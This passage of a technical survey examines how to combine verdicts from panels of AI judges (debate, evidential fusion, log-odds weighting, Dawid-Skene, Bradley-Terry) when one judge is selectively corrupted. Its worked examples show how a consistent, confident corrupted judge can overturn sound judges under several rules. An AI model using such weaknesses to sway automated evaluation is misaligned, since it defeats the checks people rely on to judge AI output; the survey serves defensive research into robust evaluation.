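Good arguments can persuade too. In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer exam questions and then read one another's reasoning. When at least one peer had the right answer, copies that had been wrong adopted it 40.4% of the time. Copies that had been right switched to a peer's wrong answer 32.1% of the time. Both figures are adjusted for how many peers supported the copy's original answer.

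Even so, the group's decisions were no better than if the copies had reconsidered alone. Majority accuracy rose from 76.22% to 77.35% either way, and discussion used 57% more text. One reason is that many of the copies that were wrong had no correct peer to learn from. Another is that copies rarely sided with a lone correct peer. A copy shown one correct peer and three wrong ones answered correctly only 14.0% of the time, compared with 61.2% when two of the four peers were correct.

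Results that favour discussion more often come from comparing it with a single model. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) reports that the discussing judges in ChatEval improved correlation with human ratings by roughly 10–16% over a single judge. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), models that exchanged feedback with a partner beat the same models working alone in 19 of 21 settings. Neither comparison shows that discussion beats an independent vote. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested both with small models that judged whether answers were correct. Voting added only 0.06 points, but discussion lowered accuracy in every configuration they tested.

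In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got discussion to beat voting by making two changes. They started each debate with a varied selection from ten candidate answers, and trained the models to state their confidence accurately and take account of their peers' confidence. On school mathematics, one model reached 93.2% with these changes, compared with 90.8% for voting and 84.7% for ordinary debate. On difficult science questions, the figures were 36.1% with the changes, 33.5% for voting and 33.9% for ordinary debate.

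These changes may not transfer well to a panel with a corrupted judge. The theoretical argument for them requires confident answers to be right more often than hesitant ones, and a corrupted judge can be confidently wrong. There is also little variety to select from when the only verdicts are "correct" and "incorrect". Using different models might help more. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) finds that individual bias and conformity together can lock a group into a biased answer, and that mixing models makes this less likely.

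### Discussion without forced agreement

Developers can also keep the discussion but stop treating agreement as its goal. Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Free-MAD*, changed both the prompt and the final decision. The prompt tells models to look for flaws in their peers' reasoning and to change their answer only if it is clearly wrong. The decision then uses every round instead of only the last. An answer earns 20 points each time a model starts with it or keeps it, earns 30 when a model switches to it, and loses 25 when a model abandons it. Points count for half in the first round of discussion and for less in later ones. Testing each change separately gave these accuracies after one round:

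| Prompt | Majority vote | Points over all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.1% | 61.4% |
| Resist the majority | 55.7% | 64.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the points system. On logic and knowledge questions, the points system worked better with the ordinary prompt than with the prompt to resist the majority.

The points system assumes that models usually switch to better answers. If C persuades A in the three-judge example, the good answer falls from 40 points to 37.5 and the bad one rises from 20 to 45, so the bad answer wins, as it would in a majority vote. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) makes the related objection that nobody can score the correctness of reasoning during a debate without knowing the right answer.

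Making models generally more resistant to their peers doesn't solve this. Hao and colleagues prompted models to be independent in the fifth of cases where they were most likely to follow a peer. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points, but helpful ones fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

A panel can also leave some questions undecided. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three different models discuss multiple-choice questions and give a probability for each option. Their system averages the probabilities and keeps every option above a cut-off. If exactly one option remains, that is the system's answer. Otherwise, the question goes to a person. The researchers used questions with known answers to set the cut-off so that the remaining options would include the right one about 95% of the time.

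Of the 1,963 questions on which the models first disagreed, 23.9% ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. The system flagged 81.9% of all the unanimous wrong answers after the last round, but also 31.9% of the unanimous right ones. Flagging every question whose top average probability was below 95% did nearly as well, marking 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones. The models' stated probabilities evidently still reflected some doubt after their votes had become unanimous. The usefulness of the system's flags varied by subject. In law, it flagged almost everything, including 95.9% of the unanimous right answers, while in mathematics it flagged only 11.4% of the unanimous wrong ones.

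When one judge is corrupted, abstaining can send a case to a person instead of returning a wrong verdict. If A and B each give the good answer a probability of 0.95 and C gives it zero, the average is 0.63, so the simple 95% rule refers the case to a person. C could still cause needless referrals, and the rule offers no protection once C has persuaded A and B to be confident in the bad answer. The 95% guarantee assumes that new questions and the panel's behaviour on them resemble those used to set the cut-off, which would no longer hold if a judge became corrupted afterwards.

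## Weights from each source's own confidence

Consistency training and discussion both change what the judges report. Reliability weighting leaves their scores unchanged but requires a way to choose the weights. Robust multi-view learning often sets the weights separately for each item, based on how confident each source is about it. This suits a noisy sensor whose confidence drops when its readings get worse. But a corrupted judge can be both wrong and confident, so whether the method works for judges depends heavily on where the confidence estimate comes from.

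### Inverse-variance weighting

Statistics offers a standard way to weight noisy measurements. Suppose judge k's score equals the answer's true quality plus a random error, which averages zero and has variance σ_k². If the judges' errors are independent, a weighted average of their scores has variance

w_1²σ_1² + w_2²σ_2² + … + w_N²σ_N²

Minimising this while keeping the sum of the weights at one gives

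w_k = (1/σ_k²) / (1/σ_1² + 1/σ_2² + … + 1/σ_N²)

so a judge with four times the variance gets a quarter of the weight. No other weights that sum to one give a lower variance. If the errors also follow a normal distribution, no unbiased estimate of any kind does better.

Suppose A and B each have a variance of 1 and C has a variance of 4. The weights are 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, and the combined score has a variance of 0.44. Equal weights would give 0.67, and dropping C would give 0.50, so a judge that is merely noisy is worth keeping at a low weight.

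A developer could estimate the variances in the formula by asking each judge to score the same answer several times. The spread of the scores measures noise, but it doesn't reveal a judge that makes the same error every time. In the earlier example, C gave the good answer 0 and the bad answer 10. If C repeated those scores on every call, its estimated variance would be close to zero and it would get almost all the weight. For the good answer to win, C's estimated variance would have to be more than 1.25 times that of A and B.

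Using each judge's mean squared error (its variance plus the square of its bias) in place of its variance would solve this. C's errors in the example are −7.5 and 6.5 points, so its mean squared error is about 49. If A and B have a mean squared error of 1, C's weight falls to about 0.01. But measuring these errors requires answers of known quality, so this remedy needs an anchor.

Inverse-variance weighting also usually gives each source one weight for all items. *Trusted Multi-View Classification* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues against this because a source's quality often varies from item to item. For example, one patient's diagnosis may need only an MRI scan, while another's may need a PET scan.

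### Evidence, belief and uncertainty

Han and colleagues train a separate neural network on each view. A classifier normally ends in a softmax layer, which turns outputs into probabilities that sum to one. They replace this layer with one that sets negative outputs to zero and keeps positive ones. They treat the results as amounts of evidence, e_1 to e_K, for the K classes. Training rewards evidence for the correct class and applies a gradually increasing penalty to evidence for the others.

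Adding one to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, α_k = e_k + 1. This is a distribution over the class probabilities themselves. It is flat when there is no evidence and narrows as evidence accumulates. If S is the sum of the parameters, the view's belief in class k and its overall uncertainty are

b_k = e_k / S  and  u = K / S

The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to one. The estimated probability of class k is α_k / S.

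With two classes, a view with evidence (8, 0) has parameters 9 and 1, so S is 10. Its belief in class one is 0.80 and its uncertainty is 0.20. A second view with evidence (0, 1) has parameters 1 and 2, which give a belief of 0.33 in class two and an uncertainty of 0.67. This second view gives class two a probability of 0.67, the same as a view with evidence (5, 11), whose uncertainty is only 0.11. The probability alone therefore doesn't show how weak the second view is.

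Dempster's rule of combination merges the two views. We first calculate the conflict κ by multiplying each belief of one view by the other view's beliefs in different classes, and adding up the products. Here that is 0.80 × 0.33, or 0.27. The rule discards this conflicting part and rescales the rest. Marking the second view's values with a prime, the combined values are

belief in class k = (b_k b′_k + b_k u′ + b′_k u) / (1 − κ)

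uncertainty = u u′ / (1 − κ)

For class one, the numerator is 0.80 × 0.67 = 0.53, and dividing by 0.73 gives a belief of 0.73. The same steps give 0.09 for class two and 0.18 for the uncertainty. The second view barely affects the result because it has little evidence, even though the rule contains no explicit weights.

The rule is easier to analyse in terms of evidence. If E_k is the combined evidence for class k, the formulas above reduce to

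1 + E_k/K = (1 + e_k/K)(1 + e′_k/K)

and each further view adds another factor. In the example, the combined evidence is (8, 1). Adding a view never reduces the evidence for any class, so the uncertainty never rises, however much the views disagree. *A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification* (2026) criticises existing evidential methods for assuming that more opinions always reduce uncertainty.

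If judges A and B each have evidence of 8 for the good answer, their combined evidence is 48, three times the sum, because the factors multiply. C can still overturn their verdict with evidence of more than 48 for the bad answer. If C has evidence of 98, for example, the panel's belief in the bad answer is 0.66, and its uncertainty is 0.014, even lower than C's own 0.02. The rule doesn't limit how much evidence one source can contribute.

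### Allowing for conflict

*Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning* (Xu, Si and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an example in which two people name the colours of balls drawn from a box. One is red-green colour-blind, but nobody knows which. If one calls a ball red and the other calls it green, combining their opinions shouldn't make us more certain.

The ECML method averages the views' evidence. In the two-class example, the average is (4, 0.5), which gives beliefs of 0.62 and 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.31, compared with 0.18 under Dempster's rule.

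However, this uncertainty rises when evidence is weak, and conflict alone does not raise it. If one view has evidence (8, 0) and the other has (0, 8), the average is (4, 4) and the uncertainty is 0.20, the same as for either view alone or for two views that agreed. The conflict shows only in the beliefs, which are 0.40 for each class.

Averaging also makes it easier for a corrupted judge to win. With A and B at 8 each, C needs evidence of more than 16 for the bad answer, compared with more than 48 under Dempster's rule, because averaging gives no extra weight to agreement between A and B.

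ECML deals with conflict directly only during training. For each pair of views, it adds a penalty of

½ Σ_k |p_k − p′_k| × (1 − u)(1 − u′)

where p_k and p′_k are the two views' probabilities for class k. The penalty is largest when both views are certain and disagree. In the two-class example, it is 0.57 × 0.80 × 0.33, or 0.15. This is a consistency objective, so ECML belongs partly to the forced-consensus family. It is meant for training items whose views match, which reduces the risk of teaching a good view to copy a bad one.

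Xu and colleagues tested the method by adding random noise to some test items and, in others, replacing one view with data from a different class. The table shows percentage accuracy on the original and altered test sets.

| Dataset | Dempster's rule | ECML |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.5 → 92.8 | 99.4 → 94.4 |
| CUB (birds) | 90.6 → 73.4 | 98.5 → 76.5 |
| HMDB (human actions) | 65.2 → 47.2 | 90.8 → 70.8 |
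| Scene15 (places) | 67.7 → 42.3 | 76.2 → 57.0 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 92.8 → 90.2 | 95.4 → 92.4 |
| PIE (faces) | 91.9 → 61.7 | 94.7 → 84.0 |

On the altered sets, ECML also beat the next-best of five earlier methods by 1.4 to 15.8 points. On PIE, its lead over Dempster's rule grew from 3 points on the original test set to 22 on the altered one, which suggests that it handled conflict better there. Better handling of conflict can't explain its lead over Dempster's rule on HMDB, which was already 26 points on the original test set and shrank slightly on the altered one.

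Duan and colleagues use conflict to set the weights when combining the views. Their method, R-FUML, calculates each view's uncertainty u from how evenly it spreads its scores across the classes. It also calculates the view's conflict o, which is its average dissimilarity from the other views. The view's weight is proportional to

exp((1 − u)(1 − o))

Suppose A and B are certain that the good answer is better and C is certain that the bad one is. A and B each have a conflict of 0.5 and C has a conflict of 1, so C's weight is 0.23 instead of one third. Applying these weights to the judges' original scores gives the good answer 5.75 and the bad one 5.01, so the good answer wins.

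The margin is narrow because the exponent always lies between 0 and 1, so no view can get more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. In a panel of three, C always keeps at least 15% of the weight. The conflict term also depends on most judges being sound. If two of the three are corrupted in the same way, the term reduces the sound judge's weight, and in a panel of two, the term is the same for both judges.

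Duan and colleagues compared R-FUML with 15 other methods on eight datasets, with conflicting views in both the training and test data. When 60% of items had such views, R-FUML beat the next-best method by 0.2 to 3.3 points. On handwritten digits it reached 92.3%, compared with 89.1% for an earlier version called FUML and 78.6% for ECML.

In the same experiment, however, ECML, which averages evidence, was less accurate than an enhanced version of Han and colleagues' method on five of the eight datasets. This may be because the training data also contained conflicts, so ECML's penalty would have pushed good views toward bad ones.

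The weighting formula added little to R-FUML's accuracy. With 40% of items in conflict, versions that gave all views equal weight came within 0.4 points of the full method on all four datasets tested. Much of R-FUML's lead probably came from its training procedure, which reduces the influence of views with unusually high losses.

### Is the uncertainty meaningful?

The evidential methods assume that a network can learn how much evidence it has. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, question this. They worked out what a broad group of these methods would learn with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. For the usual classification setup, their result implies that

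e_k = ν × (true probability of class k)

where ν depends on a training setting. The total evidence is therefore ν for every item, and the uncertainty K/(K + ν) never varies. It doesn't shrink as the training data grow, either.

Han and colleagues' loss differs in some details, so this result may not apply to it exactly. But real networks trained this way do give different items different uncertainties. Shen and colleagues conclude that the methods work mainly as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and that they succeed in applications despite estimating uncertainty poorly. Such a detector could help with a broken camera, but it might not help with a corrupted judge, because the judge's verdicts can look ordinary.

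Duan and colleagues make a simpler objection, that evidential uncertainty depends only on the number of classes and the total evidence. A view with evidence of 5 for each of three classes favours none of them, yet its uncertainty is only 0.17.

They also tested how well different uncertainty scores separate clean items from conflicting ones. At a threshold with a true positive rate of 95%, two recent evidential methods had false positive rates of 85–94% on four datasets. Random scores would have a rate of 95%, so these uncertainties were almost useless. R-FUML's rate ranged from 9% on fashion images to 57% on satellite images.

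### Learning which views to trust

*Enhancing Multi-View Classification Reliability with Adaptive Rejection* (Liu, Chen and Yue, 2025) notes that a vague uncertainty score leaves it unclear whether to trust a prediction. Its method decides whether to accept or reject each view's prediction and uses these decisions when combining the views. Rejection can help a panel a lot, but a mistaken rejection does more harm than a mistake under gentler weighting. In the three-judge panel, the good answer wins by 7.5 to 3.5 if C is rejected and the rest are averaged, but the bad answer wins by 7.0 to 3.5 if B is wrongly rejected instead.

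Another approach judges the quality of the data directly. *Quality-Aware Robust Multi-View Clustering for Heterogeneous Observation Noise* compresses each view's data and tries to reconstruct it, on the assumption that noisy data is harder to reconstruct. It scales the errors within each view, so the best-reconstructed item in every view gets a perfect quality score. This helps find the bad items in a decent view, but even a useless view has some items with high scores.

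*Bootstrapping Multi-view Learning for Test-time Noisy Correspondence* (He, Xue and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to recognise unreliable views. Earlier methods learn their weights from clean data and then apply them to damaged data. Here, the researchers create damaged data during training by replacing some of an item's views with the corresponding views of another item. They know which views they replaced, so they can train the network to give those a reliability near zero and the others a reliability near one.

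For each view, the network receives the view's features, the uncertainty of its prediction and a measure of how much that prediction differs from the other views' predictions. The final prediction is the sum of the views' outputs, each weighted by its reliability. Each pass through the training data uses a new set of mismatches.

He et al. compared the method with nine others on two groups of five datasets. Without any mismatches, it beat the next-best method by an average of 3.1 points on one group and 5.3 on the other. At the highest level of mismatching, it led by 7.3 and 6.5 points.

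They also tested the method with parts removed, on indoor scenes that each had a photograph, a depth map and a caption. The columns show accuracy at three levels of mismatching.

| Version | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 68.2 | 64.5 | 61.0 |
| Without each view's own uncertainty | 67.6 | 64.2 | 60.8 |
| Without disagreement between views | 67.0 | 61.8 | 56.8 |
| Without training on known mismatches | 64.5 | 58.5 | 52.1 |
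| With the same mismatches throughout training | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.0 |

A view's own uncertainty contributed little, at most 1.1 points at any level tested. Disagreement with the other views mattered more, especially when mismatches were common. The biggest gains came from showing the network which views were wrong and varying the examples. Reusing the same mismatches did more harm than leaving out the reliability training, because the model learned those particular mismatches instead of how to recognise new ones.

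A developer could train a similar network for a panel of judges by attaching some verdicts to the wrong answers and teaching the network to spot them. The network would probably learn to catch these accidental mismatches, but an attacker who corrupts one judge can choose an error that the network won't recognise. It might therefore miss a corrupted judge that gives a relevant and plausible justification for the wrong verdict.

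### Confidence signals for AI judges

An AI judge doesn't output evidence in this sense, so a developer would need a substitute. The easiest is stated confidence, the judge's own estimate of how likely its verdict is to be right. Another is token probabilities, which the model assigns to the possible next words or symbols. When the judge is about to write a score from 1 to 10, these probabilities give a mean and a variance from a single call, but some providers don't make them available. A third is the spread of the judge's verdicts over repeated calls.

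Repeated calls fit the evidential method neatly because we can count each verdict as one unit of evidence. A judge that prefers the first answer in all of eight calls has evidence (8, 0), like the first view in the worked example. But this rewards consistency, whether or not the judge is right. Suppose A and B each prefer the good answer in six of eight calls, while C prefers the bad answer in all eight. Dempster's rule gives

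good answer: 2 × [(1 + 6/2)(1 + 6/2)(1 + 0) − 1] = 30

bad answer: 2 × [(1 + 2/2)(1 + 2/2)(1 + 8/2) − 1] = 38

The panel picks the bad answer, although two of its three judges usually prefer the good one. Averaging the evidence produces a tie. If each judge casts one vote for the answer it prefers more often, the good answer wins 2 to 1. Repeated runs in *Rating Roulette* showed that sound judges can be as inconsistent as A and B.

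Stated confidence contains some information about accuracy. In the debates that Wang, Xie and colleagues studied, it helped identify wrong answers on which the models had agreed, which is useful for deciding which questions to send to a person. Using confidence to weight judges against one another also requires one judge's 90% to mean the same as another's.

A developer could make these figures comparable by testing each judge on answers of known quality and checking how often it is right when it reports 90% confidence. If a judge is right only 70% of the time, its future reports of 90% should count as 70%. This corrects ordinary overconfidence, but it doesn't catch selective corruption unless the test answers happen to include affected items, because the judge's confidence is justified on everything else.

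## Weights learned from agreement across many items

A developer can also weight each judge by its accuracy over many items. If the developer knows the right verdicts on some items, they can count how often each judge was right. Otherwise, they can estimate accuracy from how often the judges agree with one another. With either method, a judge that is usually wrong should lose its influence, however confident it is.

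### Log-odds weights

Suppose each judge votes for one of two answers, and judge k is right with probability p_k. Suppose also that the judges' errors are independent and that, before anyone votes, each answer is equally likely to be the better one. A vote by judge k for the first answer then multiplies the odds that this answer is better by p_k/(1 − p_k), and a vote for the second answer divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote counts for

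w_k = ln( p_k / (1 − p_k) )

and the panel should pick the answer with the larger total. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no other rule is right more often under these assumptions. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out a convenient property of the formula, that each voter's weight depends only on that voter's own accuracy. This holds only because the errors are independent, which Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, call the only truly restrictive assumption.

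Judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 get weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41. The best judge outweighs the other two combined, so the weighted vote always matches its verdict and is right 90% of the time. A plain majority vote would be right 87.6% of the time. If the weakest judge improved to 0.8, the two weaker judges together could outvote the best one, and the weighted vote would be right 92.8% of the time.

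A judge that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and a judge that does worse gets a negative weight. At an accuracy of 0.1 the weight is −2.20, so the judge's vote for an answer counts as evidence against it. A judge known to be wrong 90% of the time is therefore as informative as one that is right 90% of the time. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) derives an upper limit on the panel's error rate that shows the same symmetry. Each judge contributes a factor of 2√(p(1 − p)) to the limit, where p is the judge's accuracy. The factor is 0.6 for an accuracy of either 0.9 or 0.1, and 1 for a judge that guesses.

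In the three-judge example, where only C prefers the bad answer, suppose A and B were each right on 85 of 100 items. Each then has a weight of 1.73, for a total of 3.47. If C was right on 95, its weight is 2.94 and the good answer wins. If C was right on 97, its weight is 3.48 and the bad answer wins. Log-odds weights let a judge with a near-perfect record overrule two good ones, which is correct when that judge is an honest expert but not when it is selectively corrupted.

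These weights are meant for votes. Applying them to the judges' scores would give C 46% of the total weight even if C were right on 95 items out of 100, and its extreme scores of 0 and 10 would make the bad answer win.

### Records from a small labelled sample

The developer has to estimate each judge's accuracy from a limited number of items, and the log-odds formula can give extreme weights when the sample is small. A judge that gets all ten test items right has an estimated accuracy of 1 and an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich show that no rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies. For very small samples, they analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight can't exceed one half, which also limits how much it can favour an outstanding judge. With accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the weights would be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so the best judge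 would only tie with the other two combined.

Li keeps the log-odds but adds one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to each judge's record. A judge who was right ten times out of ten then gets a weight of ln(11/1), or 2.40, which is less than the 2.77 for a judge who was right 95 times out of 100.

Li tested weights of this kind on two benchmarks of paired answers with known correct verdicts. JudgeBench has 350 pairs and 38 judges, and RewardBench has 2,985 pairs and 104 judges. Li used half the pairs to compile the judges' records and the other half to test the panel, then averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

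| Rule | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.4 | 90.2 |
| Weights proportional to accuracy | 70.7 | 91.0 |
| Log-odds weights, all judges | 73.9 | 93.6 |
| Log-odds weights, best three judges | 80.3 | 95.7 |

Log-odds weights beat the majority vote by about three points, but keeping only three judges helped more on JudgeBench than weighting did. In theory, keeping a weak judge should never hurt if we know its accuracy and its errors are independent of the other judges' errors. Weighting probably helped less because the judges' errors are related, so the formula counts a mistake shared by many mediocre judges as many separate pieces of evidence.

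Li still recommends keeping nearly all judges when the goal is an accurate probability and not just a verdict. After the panel's probabilities were adjusted to match the labelled sample, the average log loss on JudgeBench was 0.016 with all judges and 0.019 with the best five. On RewardBench, the full panel needed 75 labels to reach a loss of 0.01, while the best five judges needed more than 300. The loss fell sharply at around 30 labels, but only with one adjustment method.

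These losses are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. A loss of 0.016 corresponds to giving the correct verdict a probability of about 98%, yet the same panels were right only 74–80% of the time before the adjustment. Such adjustments normally change a panel's confidence but reverse few of its verdicts. The accuracy figures are probably a more reliable measure of what weighting achieves.

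### Estimating accuracy without labels

Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate each judge's accuracy without knowing the right verdicts. A common version of their procedure first treats the majority verdict on each item as the truth. It scores every judge against those verdicts and converts the scores into log-odds weights. It then uses the weights to recalculate the probability that each verdict is right, and rescores the judges against those probabilities. It repeats these last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

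Suppose judges with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% vote on a large number of pairs. They agree with the majority on 88%, 86% and 70% of pairs respectively, so the first accuracy estimates overrate the weakest judge and make the other two look almost equal. Later rounds lower the weakest judge's estimate to about 60% and slowly separate the other two.

To see how agreement can reveal accuracy, let a_k = 2p_k − 1, which is how much more often judge k is right than wrong. Let c_jk be how much more often judges j and k agree than disagree. Two independent judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

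c_jk = a_j a_k

Three judges give three such equations with three unknowns, and solving them for judge A gives

a_A² = c_AB c_AC / c_BC

In the example, the first two judges agree on 74% of pairs, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. The values of c are therefore 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. The formula gives a_A² = 0.64, so a_A is 0.8 and the first judge's estimated accuracy is 0.9, which matches its true accuracy.

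But a_A could also be −0.8. Judges with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would agree with one another exactly as often, so the two panels can't be distinguished using unlabelled data alone. The usual solution is to assume that most judges are better than chance. The method can then handle a single judge that inverts every verdict. If the third judge's accuracy were 0.1, it would agree with the others on only 18% and 26% of pairs. The method would estimate that judge's accuracy correctly and count its votes in reverse.

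The full Dawid–Skene model gives each judge a table with the probability of each possible verdict for each true label. It can therefore describe a judge of computer code that often rejects correct programs but rarely accepts broken ones. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) explain in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* that the model assumes a judge behaves the same way throughout and that an item's true label is the only thing about it that affects the verdict. Selective corruption breaks this assumption because the judge can treat two items with the same true label very differently.

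In *SkillAggregation*, Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues (2024) applied the method to panels of small language models that judged whether answers were true, whether dialogue replies contained made-up information, and which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. Dawid–Skene beat majority voting on all three tasks. For two of them, however, the researchers had used labelled examples to remove judges that performed near or below chance, which made the panels more likely to meet the method's assumptions. On Li's benchmarks, Dawid–Skene was right on 70.9% of JudgeBench pairs and 92.7% of RewardBench pairs. On both, it did better than majority voting and worse than log-odds weights based on labels.

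In one version of Sun and colleagues' method, a small language model reads each question and predicts how reliable each judge will be on it. This is closer to what selective corruption requires, but the method learns these predictions from the judges' verdicts. It could therefore detect that a judge is unreliable on one topic only if the other judges, or the small model itself, pointed to the right verdicts there.

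### Weights for rating scales

Judges often give scores from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between two verdicts. Dawid–Skene then has to estimate 20 separate probabilities for each judge, because it ignores the order of the scores and treats a 4 as no closer to a 5 than to a 1. Ahn (2026) developed AGORA, described in a paper of the same name, to need fewer items. It assumes that each answer has a true quality q and that a judge gives it a score of at least k with probability

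σ(αq − β_k)

where σ is the logistic function. The judge's reliability α measures how strongly its scores respond to quality. The thresholds β_k describe how it uses the scale, so a lenient judge has low thresholds. A five-point scale requires only five numbers per judge.

AGORA estimates these numbers by alternating between the answers' qualities and the judges' parameters, much as Dawid–Skene does. A judge's weight in the final score is roughly proportional to α². Constant bias doesn't lower a judge's weight because the thresholds absorb it. A judge that scores at random gets almost no weight. When judges score several aspects of an answer, such as coherence and relevance, AGORA also learns how the aspects are related and uses scores on one to improve estimates of another.

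Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from a pool of ten models. The benchmarks were 1,600 news summaries (SummEval), 360 dialogue responses (Topical-Chat) and 19,725 translated segments (WMT22). The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings when the method had 50 items and when it had all of them.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | WMT22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.518, 0.543 | 0.715, 0.703 | 0.441, 0.434 |
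| Dawid–Skene | 0.514, 0.561 | 0.702, 0.717 | 0.420, 0.438 |
| Mean without the least-agreeing judge | 0.538, 0.562 | 0.719, 0.710 | 0.452, 0.437 |
| AGORA | 0.545, 0.568 | 0.728, 0.729 | 0.450, 0.439 |

Dawid–Skene did worse than the plain mean on all three benchmarks with 50 items, but better on all three with the full set. AGORA beat the mean in at least 95% of the panels at both sizes, though its average lead was never more than 0.03. A simpler rule, leaving out the judge that agreed least with the others, achieved about three-quarters of AGORA's gain on the summaries and slightly beat AGORA on small sets of translations, but it achieved much less of the gain on the dialogue responses.

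How many items AGORA needs depends on how much the judges differ in reliability. If all are equally reliable, the plain mean is already about as good as any weighting. Otherwise, the number of items needed to beat the mean falls with the square of the relative spread in reliability, so doubling the spread cuts the number to about a quarter. Ahn gives the example of five judges whose scores correlate with true quality at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. In theory, AGORA then has an even chance of beating the mean with 23 items and a 90% chance with 53. In simulations, it did slightly worse than predicted with small samples. It beat the mean 47% of the time with 25 items, compared with a predicted 55%, and 96% of the time with 100.

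None of these panels included a deliberately corrupted judge. AGORA also requires α to be positive, so the lowest weight it can give a judge that inverts every score is near zero. This limits the damage but discards the information that a negative weight would recover.

### Weights for pairwise comparisons

When judges compare answers two at a time, the standard way to turn their verdicts into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer i a strength s_i and assumes that i beats j with probability σ(s_i − s_j). Two recent methods add a sensitivity d_k for each judge, so that judge k prefers i with probability

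σ( d_k (s_i − s_j) )

A judge with high sensitivity reliably detects small differences, while one with sensitivity near zero is close to guessing. Both methods estimate the strengths and sensitivities together, without labels.

Qian and colleagues fitted this model to the probabilities that eight small open models gave when comparing texts. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores.

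| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Bradley–Terry, equal judges | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| Bradley–Terry, adjusted with human labels | 0.502 | 0.584 |
| Bradley–Terry, learned sensitivities | 0.505 | 0.598 |

Most of the improvement over averaging came from fitting one coherent ranking. The learned sensitivities added only about 0.01, but they did at least as well as using human labels to adjust each judge's confidence, even though the researchers fitted that adjustment on the test data.

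Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, used the model to rank 20 chatbots. Ten AI judges compared the chatbots' responses on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' responses. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 when all judges counted equally. GPT-4 moved from third place to first, where most people at the time would have put it.

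In their simulations, the equal-weight model, which ignores differences between judges, also produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true strengths less often as the number of comparisons grew. More data narrowed the intervals without removing the bias, so a wrong ranking appeared more certain. With learned sensitivities, coverage stayed close to 95%.

Whether this helps against a corrupted judge depends on what the sensitivities measure. In Qian and colleagues' SummEval results, the sensitivities correlated at 0.72 with how well each judge matched human scores, but at 0.90 with how rarely it contradicted itself by preferring one text to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The researchers acknowledge that a very consistent judge can gain weight even if it disagrees with the rest of the panel.

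Suppose that in many separate pairs, A and B each give the better answer a probability of 0.65, while C gives it only 0.02. Sensitivities must be positive, so the model can't fit C as well as A and B. If it follows A and B, it has to treat C as a guesser, and its log loss summed over the three judges is 1.99 per pair. If it follows C and treats A and B as guessers, the loss is only 1.48. The best fit therefore ranks the worse answer higher in every pair. A and B would each need to give the better answer a probability of about 0.87 for the best fit to follow them instead.

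Allowing negative sensitivities would reduce the loss to 1.39 by reading C's verdicts in reverse. The opposite ranking would fit equally well, with A and B as the inverted judges, so choosing between them would still require assuming that most judges are sound, as in Dawid–Skene. Xu and colleagues chose positive sensitivities partly because they think AI judges rarely behave adversarially. That choice is reasonable when judges are only noisy, but it rules out reversing an inverted judge's verdicts to make them useful.

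### What crowdsourcing found about adversaries

Researchers who use online workers to label data have studied hostile participants more directly. In *Confident in the Crowd*, Burke and Klein (2021) simulated a pool of 40 ordinary workers with an average accuracy of 60%, five experts with 85%, and up to 40 adversaries with 15%. One rule weighted each worker's vote by how often that worker had agreed with the earlier consensus. In a separate test, this rule had raised accuracy to 78%, from 71% for a plain majority vote. But its accuracy fell quickly as the number of adversaries grew, and dropped below that of a plain majority vote when they made up about 30% of the pool.

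The averages may explain why this happened so far below 50%. If everyone votes, the 45 honest workers cast only 11.5 more right votes than wrong ones. Each adversary casts 0.7 more wrong votes than right ones, so about 16 adversaries, or 27% of the pool, are enough to cancel out the honest workers. After that, the consensus is often wrong, and the rule gives more weight to the workers who helped make it wrong. A plain majority vote makes the same initial mistakes but doesn't carry them over into later questions.

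Two probabilistic methods, which used the workers' records to calculate how likely each label was, kept their accuracy until adversaries made up about 35% of the pool, but their results varied much more from run to run as adversaries were added. Unlike the voting rules, these methods could collect labels from more workers, and then from known experts, whenever confidence in a label was too low, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their resilience came from better weights.

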